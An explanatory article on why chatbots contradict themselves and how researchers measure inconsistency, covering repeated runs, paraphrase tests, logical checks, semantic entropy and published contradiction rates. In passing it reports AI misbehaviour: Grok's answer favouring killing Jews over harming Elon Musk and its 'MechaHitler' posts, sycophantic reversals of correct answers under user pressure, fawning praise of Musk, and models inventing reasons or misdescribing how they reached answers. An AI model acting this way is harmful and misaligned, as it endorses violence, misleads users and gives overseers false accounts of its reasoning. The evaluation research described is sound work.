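# Why chatbots contradict themselves, and how to weigh viral reports that one endorsed mass killing

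## What counts as a chatbot contradicting itself?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, run on large language models, which are statistical systems that have learned patterns from very large amounts of text. These chatbots can give opposite answers to the same question in separate conversations, and even within a single sentence.

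A small test from December 2025 illustrates most of what counts as a chatbot contradicting itself. The technology site Gizmodo asked Grok which US states have no letter R in their names. There are 29, but Grok listed 12, wrongly including California. In a new chat window, it listed only ten and gave California as an example of a state that does have an R. It also gave Texas, which does not. When the reporter falsely insisted that Maine has an R, Grok rejected the claim. When the reporter insisted again, Grok stated both that Maine has an R and that it does not. The test appears near the end of Gizmodo's *Grok Would Still Choose Killing All Jews Over Destroying Elon Musk's Brain* (2025), whose title refers to a far graver answer about xAI's founder.

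### Models, chatbots and sessions

A language model performs one operation over and over. It reads a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. The software then draws one token, at random but with better odds for the more probable ones, adds it to the end of the text and hands the longer text back to the model. Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, illustrate this with the question of which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig. Suppose that each token is a single letter and that the answer so far reads "It is the river O". The right continuation is k, because the river is the Oker. If the draw brings up a d instead, the answer is on its way to the Oder, a real river in the wrong place. Nothing in the procedure goes back to delete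 the d. Fingscheidt and colleagues compare it to dictation, where the speaker can add a correction but cannot unsay a word. (How adventurous the draw is depends on settings, chiefly one with the name temperature.)

Tokens also explain why spelling questions are hard for chatbots. The model processes "California" as one or a few chunks rather than as individual letters.

A chatbot consists of such a model plus whatever its operator has built around it. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. These instructions influence the model's output, but the model may not follow them exactly. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, doubts that models "precisely understand their system prompts", since they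 are still predicting the next word. Filters can stop a message before it appears. Some products also have a memory, which stores notes from earlier conversations and adds them to later ones.

The context is all the text that the model reads before it replies: the system prompt, stored memory, earlier turns and the latest question. A session is one conversation from start to finish. A run is a single attempt at generating a reply to a given prompt. A new session normally doesn't include text from the old one, so when the reporter opened a new window, Grok's model would ordinarily have had no record of its earlier list.

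*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) attributes self-contradiction to this kind of gap, on the grounds that a model generates each output independently of its past assertions. That is roughly true between sessions but too strong within one, because the earlier turns are part of the context and shift the probabilities. Still, the basic procedure includes no step that checks a new reply against those turns.

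### The test for a contradiction

Researchers have no common definition. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found that researchers often coin a definition to suit their own study, use a very broad one or leave the term undefined. A workable definition is that a chatbot contradicts itself when two of its outputs cannot both be true, or when they give opposite verdicts on the same question. The second condition covers advice and moral judgements, which some philosophers would not call true or false.

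The first half goes back to Aristotle, who held that the same thing cannot be both true and not true of one subject at the same time and in the same respect. For a chatbot, the relevant time is the time its statements describe. Two replies given a week apart contradict each other if they disagree on how to spell California, but not if each describes that day's weather in Paris.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) explains that Aristotle also separated contradictories, one of which must be true, from contraries, which can both be false. Grok produced both kinds. Two sessions disagreed about whether "California" contains an R, so one of them was right. The counts of 12 and 10 are contraries, because they can't both be right and are in fact both wrong. So when a chatbot contradicts itself, at least one answer is false, and there may be no reason to trust the other.

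*Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a checklist for contradictions within a single reply. Two passages must make incompatible claims about the same object, under the same conditions, at the same time and measured in the same way, and the reply must retract neither. Hedges ("possibly", "more likely") and plain mistakes do not count. The label is hard to apply even with these rules. The team compared several AI judges with human annotators on 2,500 replies, using F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms. The best judge scored 62.5% on contradictions, while every judge scored above 90% on spotting stray working notes in an answer.

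A chatbot is consistent to the degree that it gives equivalent answers to equivalent questions, but consistent answers can still be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer that keeps the same meaning both across repeated random runs (15 in its experiments) and when the software always picks the most probable token. Repeating the question will not expose such an error.

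### Where the two statements stand

Some contradictions occur within a single reply. When Gizmodo tested several chatbots on the letter R in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro brought up the letter T unprompted, introduced "the 10 states" without one, and then listed 27 (*ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine*). Fingscheidt and colleagues give a shorter example, in which a small version of Meta's Llama 3 said that the river through Braunschweig is the Oder, then added in the same sentence, "however, the Oder River does not flow through Braunschweig". They regard the second half as a useful reaction to the first, possible because the model's output is fed back to it as input while it generates the rest. Under Wang and colleagues' checklist, this is a borderline case, since the sentence rejects the Oder without naming another river. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that consistency errors in long stories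 rise roughly in line with the number of words, so a model that writes little may look more consistent than it is.

Other contradictions arise between turns of one conversation, as with Maine, but can be much harder to see. *RankJudge* (2026), a system that plants flaws in artificial conversations to test AI judges, includes a type of flaw in which "primary factor" in one turn becomes "one of several factors" in a later one. It is debatable whether this is a contradiction, because a primary factor can be one of several, but it is at least a change of position that a user would want to know about.

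California's move from one list to the other is a contradiction between runs. In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) call this "randomness inconsistency" and attribute it to the random draw, rounding errors and other irregularities in the computation.

Two wordings of one question can also get different answers. To the model a rephrased prompt is a different text, and it may yield different probabilities. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared short questions about single facts with long questions that bundled the same facts together. Almost all the models were more accurate on the short ones, so they must have got some facts right when asked singly and wrong in the bundle. (This goes a little beyond rewording, since the long question also asks for more.)

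Questions are logically linked when the answer to one limits the possible answers to another. Ahn and Yin gave GPT-4 a multiple-choice question asking for the greatest whole number n for which 101 × n² does not exceed 10,000. When asked for the correct options, it rightly chose C, which is 9, but when asked for the incorrect options, it named C again, along with D and E. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a similar problem with order, in which models asked how A relates to B work out how B relates to A, then swap the names back in the final answer without reversing the relation.

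Finally, what a chatbot recommends or describes may not match what it does. In the August test, ChatGPT put Minnesota on its list of states with an R. It then offered a sound method for counting them, which was to write out all 50 names, scan each for the letter and tick the matches. Following that method correctly would have excluded Minnesota. The two outputs are not strictly contradictory, because recommending a method is not the same as claiming to have used it. The contradiction is clearer when a chatbot falsely describes how it reached an answer. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) treats mismatches between a model's reasoning and its stated explanation as a separate category.

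### What only looks like contradiction

A chatbot does not contradict itself if it writes a villain's speech at a user's request and then condemns the villain's opinions. The two texts have different personas (the characters whose voices the model's text takes on), and only the condemnation is a verdict on those opinions. This exemption covers only requested role-play. If nobody asked for a character, a startling verdict counts like any other output.

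A chatbot can also reasonably change an answer in light of new evidence or to correct a slip. When the Gizmodo reporter asked why Minnesota was on the list, ChatGPT withdrew it, though it also cut its total from 21 to 20 when 21 had been correct. ChatGPT also correctly confirmed that Vermont has an R, then dropped that answer when the reporter said it does not. It took back an earlier claim in both exchanges, but the Minnesota question pointed to a real mistake, while the only new thing in the Vermont exchange was the user's insistence. The second pattern is called sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user seems to want.

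Two replies to an ambiguous question can also seem to conflict when they only interpret it differently. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an object is on the observer's left but on the right relative to the direction it faces. A chatbot that misreports a document the user has pasted in is not contradicting itself either. *HAD* (2025), which classifies the errors of language models, distinguishes contradiction of the supplied text from contradiction within the output.

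A product that changes between two tests can appear to contradict itself, and outsiders find this harder to rule out than any other look-alike. In August 2025 Grok answered that 24 states have an R in their names; the December list of 12 states without one implies 38. The figures are incompatible, but they were given four months apart, and the name Grok may have covered two different systems. Operators can make such changes quickly. NPR reported that xAI removed an instruction from Grok's system prompt in July 2025, after the chatbot's Nazi-themed posts. On another occasion, 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* inferred from a run of absurdly flattering answers about Musk that somebody had altered Grok within the previous few days. Such an inference is weaker evidence than a record of the change. The chatbot's own account is weaker still. In July Grok's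 posts blamed "an earlier model iteration", according to PolitiFact (2025), but Grok generates such explanations by the same word-by-word prediction as everything else it produces.

### Why the kind matters

Each kind of contradiction calls for its own test, and a positive result points to a different cause.

| Where the two statements stand | How to test for it | What a positive result suggests |
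|---|---|---|
| Within one reply | Search the reply for two incompatible passages | Early words that the model cannot take back; sheer length |
| Within one conversation | Ask again after pushback, or many turns later | Sycophancy, or poor use of earlier turns |
| Between runs | Send the identical prompt many times in new sessions | Random drawing |
| Between wordings | Ask in several wordings, with several runs of each (a paraphrase test) | Sensitivity to phrasing |
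| Between logically linked questions | Ask both questions and check the answers by logic | Trouble with negation or order |
| Between what is said and what is done | Compare the stated method with the actual output | An explanation that did not guide the answer |

A chatbot can answer a question consistently and still contradict itself when asked the reverse. Ahn and Yin found that some models, including Llama 3 and Falcon, gave similar answers when a question was repeated or reworded, but badly conflicting answers to "which are correct?" and "which are incorrect?". Across the six models they tested, those with more of this conflict also tended to make more errors on a separate set of questions about negation. Six models are a small sample, and all are now old.

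Poorly chosen test conditions can also mislead. Novikova and colleagues warn that repeated runs at a high temperature may exaggerate inconsistency, because they force the model to use words it would normally avoid. Ordinary use mixes the kinds of contradiction together. In Gizmodo's August test, Gemini 2.5 Flash said 34 states had an R in their names, then listed only 22 when the reporter asked for them. The second request was worded differently, came later in the conversation, and involved a new random draw. To find out which of these mattered, a tester would have to make each request many times, each time in a new session. If the model kept giving 34 and 22, neither chance nor the earlier turn would explain the difference well.

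## How is inconsistency measured?

Testers measure inconsistency by collecting answers that should match and counting how often they don't. The easiest tests repeat one question with a short list of possible answers. Harder tests change the wording, compare answers to logically linked questions, or allow free-text answers, where someone must first decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

### Repeated runs

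The simplest test is to send the same prompt many times, each time in a new session. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) used multiple-choice questions for this because the answers are single letters, which can be compared without judgement.

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two runs picked at random give the same answer. If N runs produce k₁ copies of one answer, k₂ copies of another and so on, then

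agreement = [k₁(k₁ − 1) + k₂(k₂ − 1) + …] ÷ [N(N − 1)]

Ten runs with seven yes and three no answers score (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) ÷ (10 × 9), or 0.53. This is a low score, because with many runs the formula approaches p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of yes answers, and this never falls below 0.5. Answers chosen by coin flip would score about 0.5.

Entropy measures how widely the answers scatter. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different answers, then

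entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 when every run gives the same answer, 1 bit for an even split between yes and no, and 2 bits for an even split among four answers. It is 0.88 bits for the seven-to-three split.

Both statistics apply to a single question. For a set of questions, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, report the total agreement rate, which is the share of questions on which all N runs agree. They calculate it once by comparing the full text of the replies, character by character, and once by comparing only the extracted answers, so that "The answer is a)" matches "a) is the answer".

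Measured inconsistency can depend heavily on whether a tester compares the chosen answers or the full text. Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature set to 0, where the software should always pick the most probable token. On 100 college mathematics questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 50% of the questions, but never produced identical text in all ten. On puzzles about whether a path returns to its start, it chose the same option every time for 99.6% of the questions and produced identical text for 46%. Most readers care only about the chosen option, so a comparison of raw text would count many differences they wouldn't notice.

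The total agreement rate also depends heavily on N, the number of runs. If a chatbot answers yes to a question 90% of the time, the probability that all its answers agree is about 0.35 for 10 runs but only 0.12 for 20. Its expected pairwise agreement is 0.82 in both cases. Total agreement rates are therefore comparable only when N is the same.

Testers also have to choose a temperature. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, uses temperature 0 to reduce variation but expects some to remain, though only in the few items where two options are almost equally probable. The college mathematics result suggests that variation sometimes affects more than a few items. Some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0, so *M-GATE* tests those at their default setting. The default is probably the better choice anyway for testers who want to know what ordinary users see.

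### Paraphrase tests

A chatbot that always gives the same answer to the same question may still answer differently when the question is reworded. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built what became a standard test of this. They tested older language models that fill in a missing word, such as Google's BERT, rather than chatbots. A consistent model should name the same television network for "Homeland premiered on ___" as for "Homeland originally aired on ___".

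The test set, ParaRel, has 328 phrasings for 38 relations, such as where a person was born. If a relation has n phrasings, each fact yields n(n − 1)/2 pairs of answers, and the score is the percentage of pairs that match. For example, four phrasings give six pairs. If three answers are NBC and one is ABC, only three pairs match, so a single different answer lowers the score from 100% to 50%.

This only works for questions with one right answer. A model asked to name a country that borders Greece could say Albania once and Bulgaria once and be right both times. Elazar and colleagues therefore measured consistency on 31 of the relations. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) describes a revised version of the test set that uses only relations with one right answer.

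The larger version of BERT gave matching answers in 61.1% of pairs. It got 48.1% of facts right with one standard phrasing, but only 29.5% right with every phrasing. The model was more consistent when it had some relevant knowledge, with consistency of 65.2% for facts it got right with at least one phrasing and 48.1% for the rest.

Elazar and colleagues took each model's top-ranked answer, so chance played no part in their results. Chatbot answers also vary by chance, so a tester needs to run each wording several times to separate the effect of wording from that of chance.

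### A worked example with 100 runs

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot a yes/no question in five wordings, 20 times each. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any test of this design.

| Wording | Yes answers | Share of yes | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0 of 20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 1 of 20 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
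| D | 2 of 20 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| E | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| All runs together | 15 of 100 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

The overall agreement, calculated from the 15 yes and 85 no answers, is (15 × 14 + 85 × 84) ÷ (100 × 99) = 0.74. The same formula gives the agreement within each wording. For D, it is (2 × 1 + 18 × 17) ÷ (20 × 19) = 0.81. The average of the five wordings is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.90 + 0.81 + 0.49) ÷ 5 = 0.84. Two runs of the same wording are therefore more likely to agree than two picked from all 100, which suggests that the wording has some effect.

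The tester can measure the size of the effect by splitting the variance by source. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) uses the law of total variance to separate the differences between reasoning problems from the differences between paraphrases of one problem. The same law can separate the differences between wordings from the differences between runs of one wording.

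Count each yes as 1 and each no as 0. The variance of such a set is p(1 − p), so for all 100 runs it is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. This total has two parts:

- Within wordings, the variances are 0, 0, 0.0475, 0.09 and 0.24, with an average of 0.0755.
- Between wordings, the five shares of yes lie at various distances from the overall share of 0.15. The squared distances are 0.0225, 0.0225, 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.2025, with an average of 0.052.

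The two parts add up to the total variance, 0.1275. Differences between wordings account for 0.052 of that, or 41%, and the other 59% is variation among runs of the same wording. Luck alone would produce some difference between wordings, but far less than this. If the 15 yes answers fell at random among the 100 runs, about 4% of the variance would lie between wordings on average.

Srikanth and colleagues also show that agreement equals 1 minus twice the average variance within groups, which here gives 0.849. This differs slightly from 0.84 because their formula allows a run to be paired with itself.

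A tester who had used only one wording would have reached very different conclusions depending on which one. With A or B, the chatbot would have seemed to always say no. But 20 no answers in a row do not prove that it never says yes, since a chatbot that says yes 14% of the time would produce such a streak in about one test in 20. With C or D, the tester would have found a clear no with rare exceptions. With E, the tester would have reported a chatbot that leans towards yes and is barely more predictable than a coin toss.

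Each of these reports would be accurate for the wording it used but misleading about the question as a whole. The overall 15% has a weakness too, because it depends on which wordings the tester happened to choose. Without E, it would be 3 out of 80, or just under 4%. Since nearly all of the effect of wording comes from E, the next step is to check whether E is really the same question.

### Logical checks

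Some tests compare a model's answers to logically linked questions. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe all such tests in one form, where a relation P between the questions implies a relation Q between the correct answers. If a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

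This makes the method useful for questions that nobody can grade yet. Fluri and colleagues put 380 forecasting questions, with 1,220 variants, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They took most of the questions from an existing collection called Autocast and created the rest. The models answered each question with a probability or a quantity. The researchers scored each check from 0 (no violation) to 1 and called any score above 0.2 a strong violation.

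| Check | What the answers must satisfy | How the score is calculated | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 1 | Distance between P(A) and 1 − P(not A) | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Every wording gets the same probability | Largest gap between any two wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A running record or total moves in only one direction over the years | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between forecast and year, signed so that 1 is the right order | 42.0% | 16.0% |
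| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | Square root of the gap between the two sides | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are now old, and their rates matter here mainly because they show what the checks can detect. On the negation check, a model that gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite a 60% chance scores 0.3. The two questions must be exact opposites. For example, the opposite of "over half of the US Senate" is "half or less", because "under half" would leave out an even split.

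Fluri and colleagues asked every question several times and used the median answer to reduce the effect of chance. They also repeated the paraphrase experiment with four identical copies of each question. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations, so most of the inconsistency came from the differences in wording.

Doing well on one check is weak evidence that a model will do well on the others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation. But the rate rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule, although the researchers don't regard the last change as significant.

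The method also works for decisions if the cases have a clear order. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether to grant bail. They then made some of the records better and some worse, and asked again. In 78 cases the model refused bal to the original suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. We can tell that these pairs of decisions are inconsistent without knowing which decision was right.

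Reversal and transitivity checks fit the same form, though that work doesn't include them. A reversal check swaps the two things in a comparison. If A is north of B, B must be south of A. A transitivity check uses three things. If A is heavier than B and B is heavier than C, A must be heavier than C. Elazar and colleagues mention that Asai and Hajishirzi had earlier used symmetry and transitivity to generate extra training questions.

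The score for either check is the share of pairs or triples that break the rule, and it should be compared with the score from random guessing. A program that answered "which is heavier?" by tossing a coin would contradict itself on half of the reversed pairs but only a quarter of the triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to a triple form a circle. A 20% failure rate is therefore close to guessing on triples but considerably better than guessing on reversals. Tests of triples grow quickly because n objects form n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, or 120 for ten objects.

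### Free text

Most people do not use chatbots for multiple-choice questions. In free text, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" mean the same thing, but ordinary entropy would count them as disagreement because the wording differs. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

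Their procedure starts by drawing ten answers to the same question at temperature 1. A second language model then compares the answers, and two of them go into the same group only if each one implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, the entropy formula is applied to the groups instead of the strings:

semantic entropy = −[P(C₁) log P(C₁) + P(C₂) log P(C₂) + …]

Here P(C₁) is the probability that an answer falls into the first group of meanings. In the full version, this is the sum of the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers in that group. Users of commercial chatbots often cannot see those probabilities, so a simpler version counts answers instead. If seven out of ten answers fall into one group, that group's probability is 0.7. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

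In one of their examples, a model was asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes answered KRAS G12D. The two answers differ by one letter, so a measure based on similarity of spelling would rate them as nearly identical. Semantic entropy would be 0.88 bits for a seven-to-three split between them, the same as for a seven-to-three split between yes and no.

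A useful measure should separate right answers from wrong ones. The test score was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 and ordinary entropy 0.69. Grouping by meaning clearly helped, but it left many errors undetected.

A high semantic entropy doesn't always mean that the chatbot contradicted itself. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" in some runs and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year, but the year does not imply the full date, so the program put them into separate groups and marked the model as uncertain, even though both answers were right. The method measures how much answers differ in meaning, so a tester looking for contradictions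 still has to check whether the groups are compatible.

Inconsistency is harder to measure in longer texts, because two biographies of the same person can differ when one covers family and the other covers work. For these texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and asked the model those questions.

### Provoking a contradiction

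Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, use a similar idea to look for contradictions directly. They try to make the model state the same fact twice, as follows:

1. The tester asks the model for a description of a subject, such as the computer scientist William T. Freeman. One of the sentences in ChatGPT's description gave his date of birth as 15 August 1955.
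2. A small program reduces each sentence to a subject, a relation and an object. Here these are "he", "was born" and the date.
3. The tester removes the object and gives the model the description up to that point, along with the gap: "He; was born; ___". The model has to write one sentence that fills it. ChatGPT wrote that he was born in 1960.
4. An analysing model, which may be the same model again, reads both sentences and the text before them. It first explains whether they contradict each other and then answers yes or no.

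In this case it correctly answered yes. Freeman was born in 1957, so both sentences were wrong. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions.

The third step matters most. If the prompt is too loose, the second sentence will be about something else, and if it is too tight, the model will just repeat itself. ChatGPT contradicted itself on only 0.2% of sentences when asked to rephrase its own sentence, 5.1% when asked to continue the description, and 17.7% when given the gap-filling prompt.

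The 17.7% comes from a test on 30 topics, in which people checked the sentence pairs for contradictions. The corresponding figures were 15.7% for GPT-4, 19.0% for Meta's Llama 2 (70B) and 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. The OpenAI models date from March 2023, so these results don't show how often current chatbots contradict themselves.

The 17.7% figure is the share of sentences for which ChatGPT, when given a special prompt on the same point, produced a second sentence that conflicted with the first. The test in effect compares two runs, and a user would normally see only the first sentence of each pair. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often sentences within a single reply contradict each other.

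When ChatGPT served as the analysing model, it detected contradictions with an F1 score of about 80%. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real contradictions that are found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ChatGPT detected contradictions in its own sentences with 84.2% precision and 83.2% recall (an F1 of 83.7%). Checking a description used 79 times as many tokens as writing it and cost about four US cents at 2023 prices.

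### What can go wrong

An automated judge's mistakes affect the measured contradiction rate. On the same ChatGPT sentences, Mündler and colleagues measured F1 scores ranging from 39.3% with Vicuna-13B as the judge to 86.5% with GPT-4. Vicuna was usually right when it flagged a contradiction, but it missed three out of four. By a rough calculation, a tester who relied on it would have reported a contradiction rate of about 5% instead of 17.7%.

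Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) gave several models short dialogues, about half of which contained a contradiction, such as a speaker who cannot eat spicy food and later eats it every day. Meta's Llama 3 (8B) caught 96.1% of the contradictory dialogues, but its overall accuracy was only 49.9% because it also wrongly flagged roughly nine in ten of the clean ones. After extra training on such dialogues, its accuracy rose to 96.9%. That score may overstate how well it learned to detect contradictions. ChatGPT had written the contradictory dialogues, while the clean ones came from two older collections, so the model could have learned to recognise the source instead.

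False alarms matter more as contradictions become rarer. ChatGPT's precision and recall as a judge imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the pairs that did not conflict (treating each sentence as one pair). This has little effect when the true rate is 17.7%. If the true rate were 1%, the same judge would flag about 4% of pairs, and four out of five of those flags would be wrong. Anyone testing a newer, more consistent model should therefore have people check a sample of the flagged pairs and a sample of the unflagged ones.

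A paraphrase can change the question without anyone noticing. Srikanth and colleagues asked crowdworkers to reword statements that bear on a judgement, such as whether it is okay to cancel a job interview. For "You are too lazy to get out of bed", they accepted a version about lacking the motivation to leave a comfortable bed but rejected one about feeling sick, because illness is a good reason to cancel. It would be reasonable for a chatbot to give different verdicts on laziness and illness, but a careless test would mark it as inconsistent.

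Human checks reduce the problem but do not remove it. When Elazar and colleagues asked graduate students to check a sample of their paraphrases, the students confirmed 95.5%, and their objections led to further corrections. Tests that use only machine-written paraphrases may also make chatbots look more consistent than they would be with real users. Srikanth and colleagues found that, on three of their four sets of problems, a model was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human-written ones, which varied more in vocabulary and grammar.

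Forced choices can hide refusals. Elazar and colleagues let their models answer only from a list of candidates, such as cities. They acknowledge that this makes the task easier, and argue that consistency would be even lower without the list. With chatbots, forced choices can make consistency look either higher or lower than it is, because declining to answer is often a real option. Suppose that in 20 runs a chatbot declines 14 times, says no four times and says yes twice. The share of yes answers is 10% if refusals count as answers and 33% if they are excluded. If the tester allows only yes or no, they won't learn that the most common response was to decline. Surveys of chatbots' values often use forced choices and have the same problem.

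Leaving out awkward subjects has a similar effect. Mündler and colleagues excluded topics on which the models refused to give useful information. This is reasonable for a study of factual errors, but their rates therefore don't cover those topics. The bail experiment handled this better, since the model could also answer "undecided". In any test, the safest course is to record refusals as a separate kind of answer and publish all the counts.

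Finally, a perfect score can hide the self-consistent errors described earlier. Elazar and colleagues included a dummy program that always gave the most common answer for each relation, so it gave everyone the same city of birth, for example. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Srikanth and colleagues tested a real, though primitive, model that was 100% consistent on one set of two-option problems but right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not detect such errors either. Where the right answer is known, testers can avoid this problem by giving credit only for facts that the model gets right in every wording. When Elazar and colleagues did this, BERT's score fell from 48.1% to 29.5%. Forecasts and moral questions usually have no answer key, so a perfect consistency score does not show whether the chatbot is right.

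## How often do chatbots contradict themselves on facts and tasks?

Published rates of self-contradiction range from a few hundredths of one per cent to almost half of all questions, depending on the model, the questions and the definition of inconsistency. The lowest rates come from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, in which Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X exceeds Y (whether one book is longer than another, for example) and, separately, whether Y exceeds X. A model contradicts itself if it gives the same answer to both questions.

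In one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. One reply gave the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, the model wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. One reply gave the reason that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these explanations might find it convincing.

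The full test had 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten runs per question. A pair counted as a failure only if it met three conditions:

- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions, for example ten out of ten for one and five out of ten for the other.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no across the whole group of similar questions.
- The question with more errors was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

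These conditions pick out systematic contradictions. A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would hardly register.

| Model | Developer | Pairs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | Alibaba | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (before chatbot training) | Meta | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 2.17% |
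| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Meta | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | Anthropic | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Anthropic | 0.45% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | OpenAI | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | Anthropic | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | Anthropic | 0.04% |

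"Thinking" here means writing out long working before answering. It seems to help, but a larger allowance for it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures from two pairs to about 12. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the model often declined to answer for lack of information with the smaller allowance, but invented reasons for a yes or a no with the larger one.

The researchers deliberately made the questions hard by keeping only places, books and people that few readers would know, so everyday questions would probably produce lower rates. Some of the smallest rates may also partly reflect ambiguous questions. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter for ambiguity and judged 2% of them ambiguous, which is higher than the failure rate of nine of the sixteen entries in the table. Chance also affects which pairs fail. When the team repeated the test with 100 runs per question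 on the eight most consistent entries, an average of 76% of the failed pairs failed again.

### Rewording and layout

Rates are much higher in paraphrase tests. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four standard collections and gave them to 13 models, set to pick the most probable token each time. The largest collection was SimpleQA, with 1,129 short factual questions, and the smallest was MATH-500, with 152 mathematics problems. The table shows how often three OpenAI models were right on the original wording, and how often their results were mixed, meaning that different wordings of the same question got different grades.

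| Model | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: mixed | MATH-500: right | MATH-500: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.1% | 39.8% | 44.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 33.8% | 79.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 29.7% | 94.4% | 7.7% |

Consistency improved with each model, but more slowly than accuracy. On SimpleQA, the share of right answers more than quadrupled from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, while the share of mixed results fell by only a quarter. On MATH-500, mixed results fell by almost three quarters and errors by about nine tenths.

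Factual answers were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers from GPT-4.1 to the same question count as consistent, while one wrong answer and one declined attempt count as mixed. Llama 3.1 8B had mixed results on only 4.2% of SimpleQA questions, mainly because it declined to answer about 95% of them.

Overall scores don't show most of this variation. When Faghih and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1's original result on each SimpleQA question with its most common result across all wordings, the result changed on 13.9% of the questions. The overall score changed by only 0.1 of a percentage point because the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

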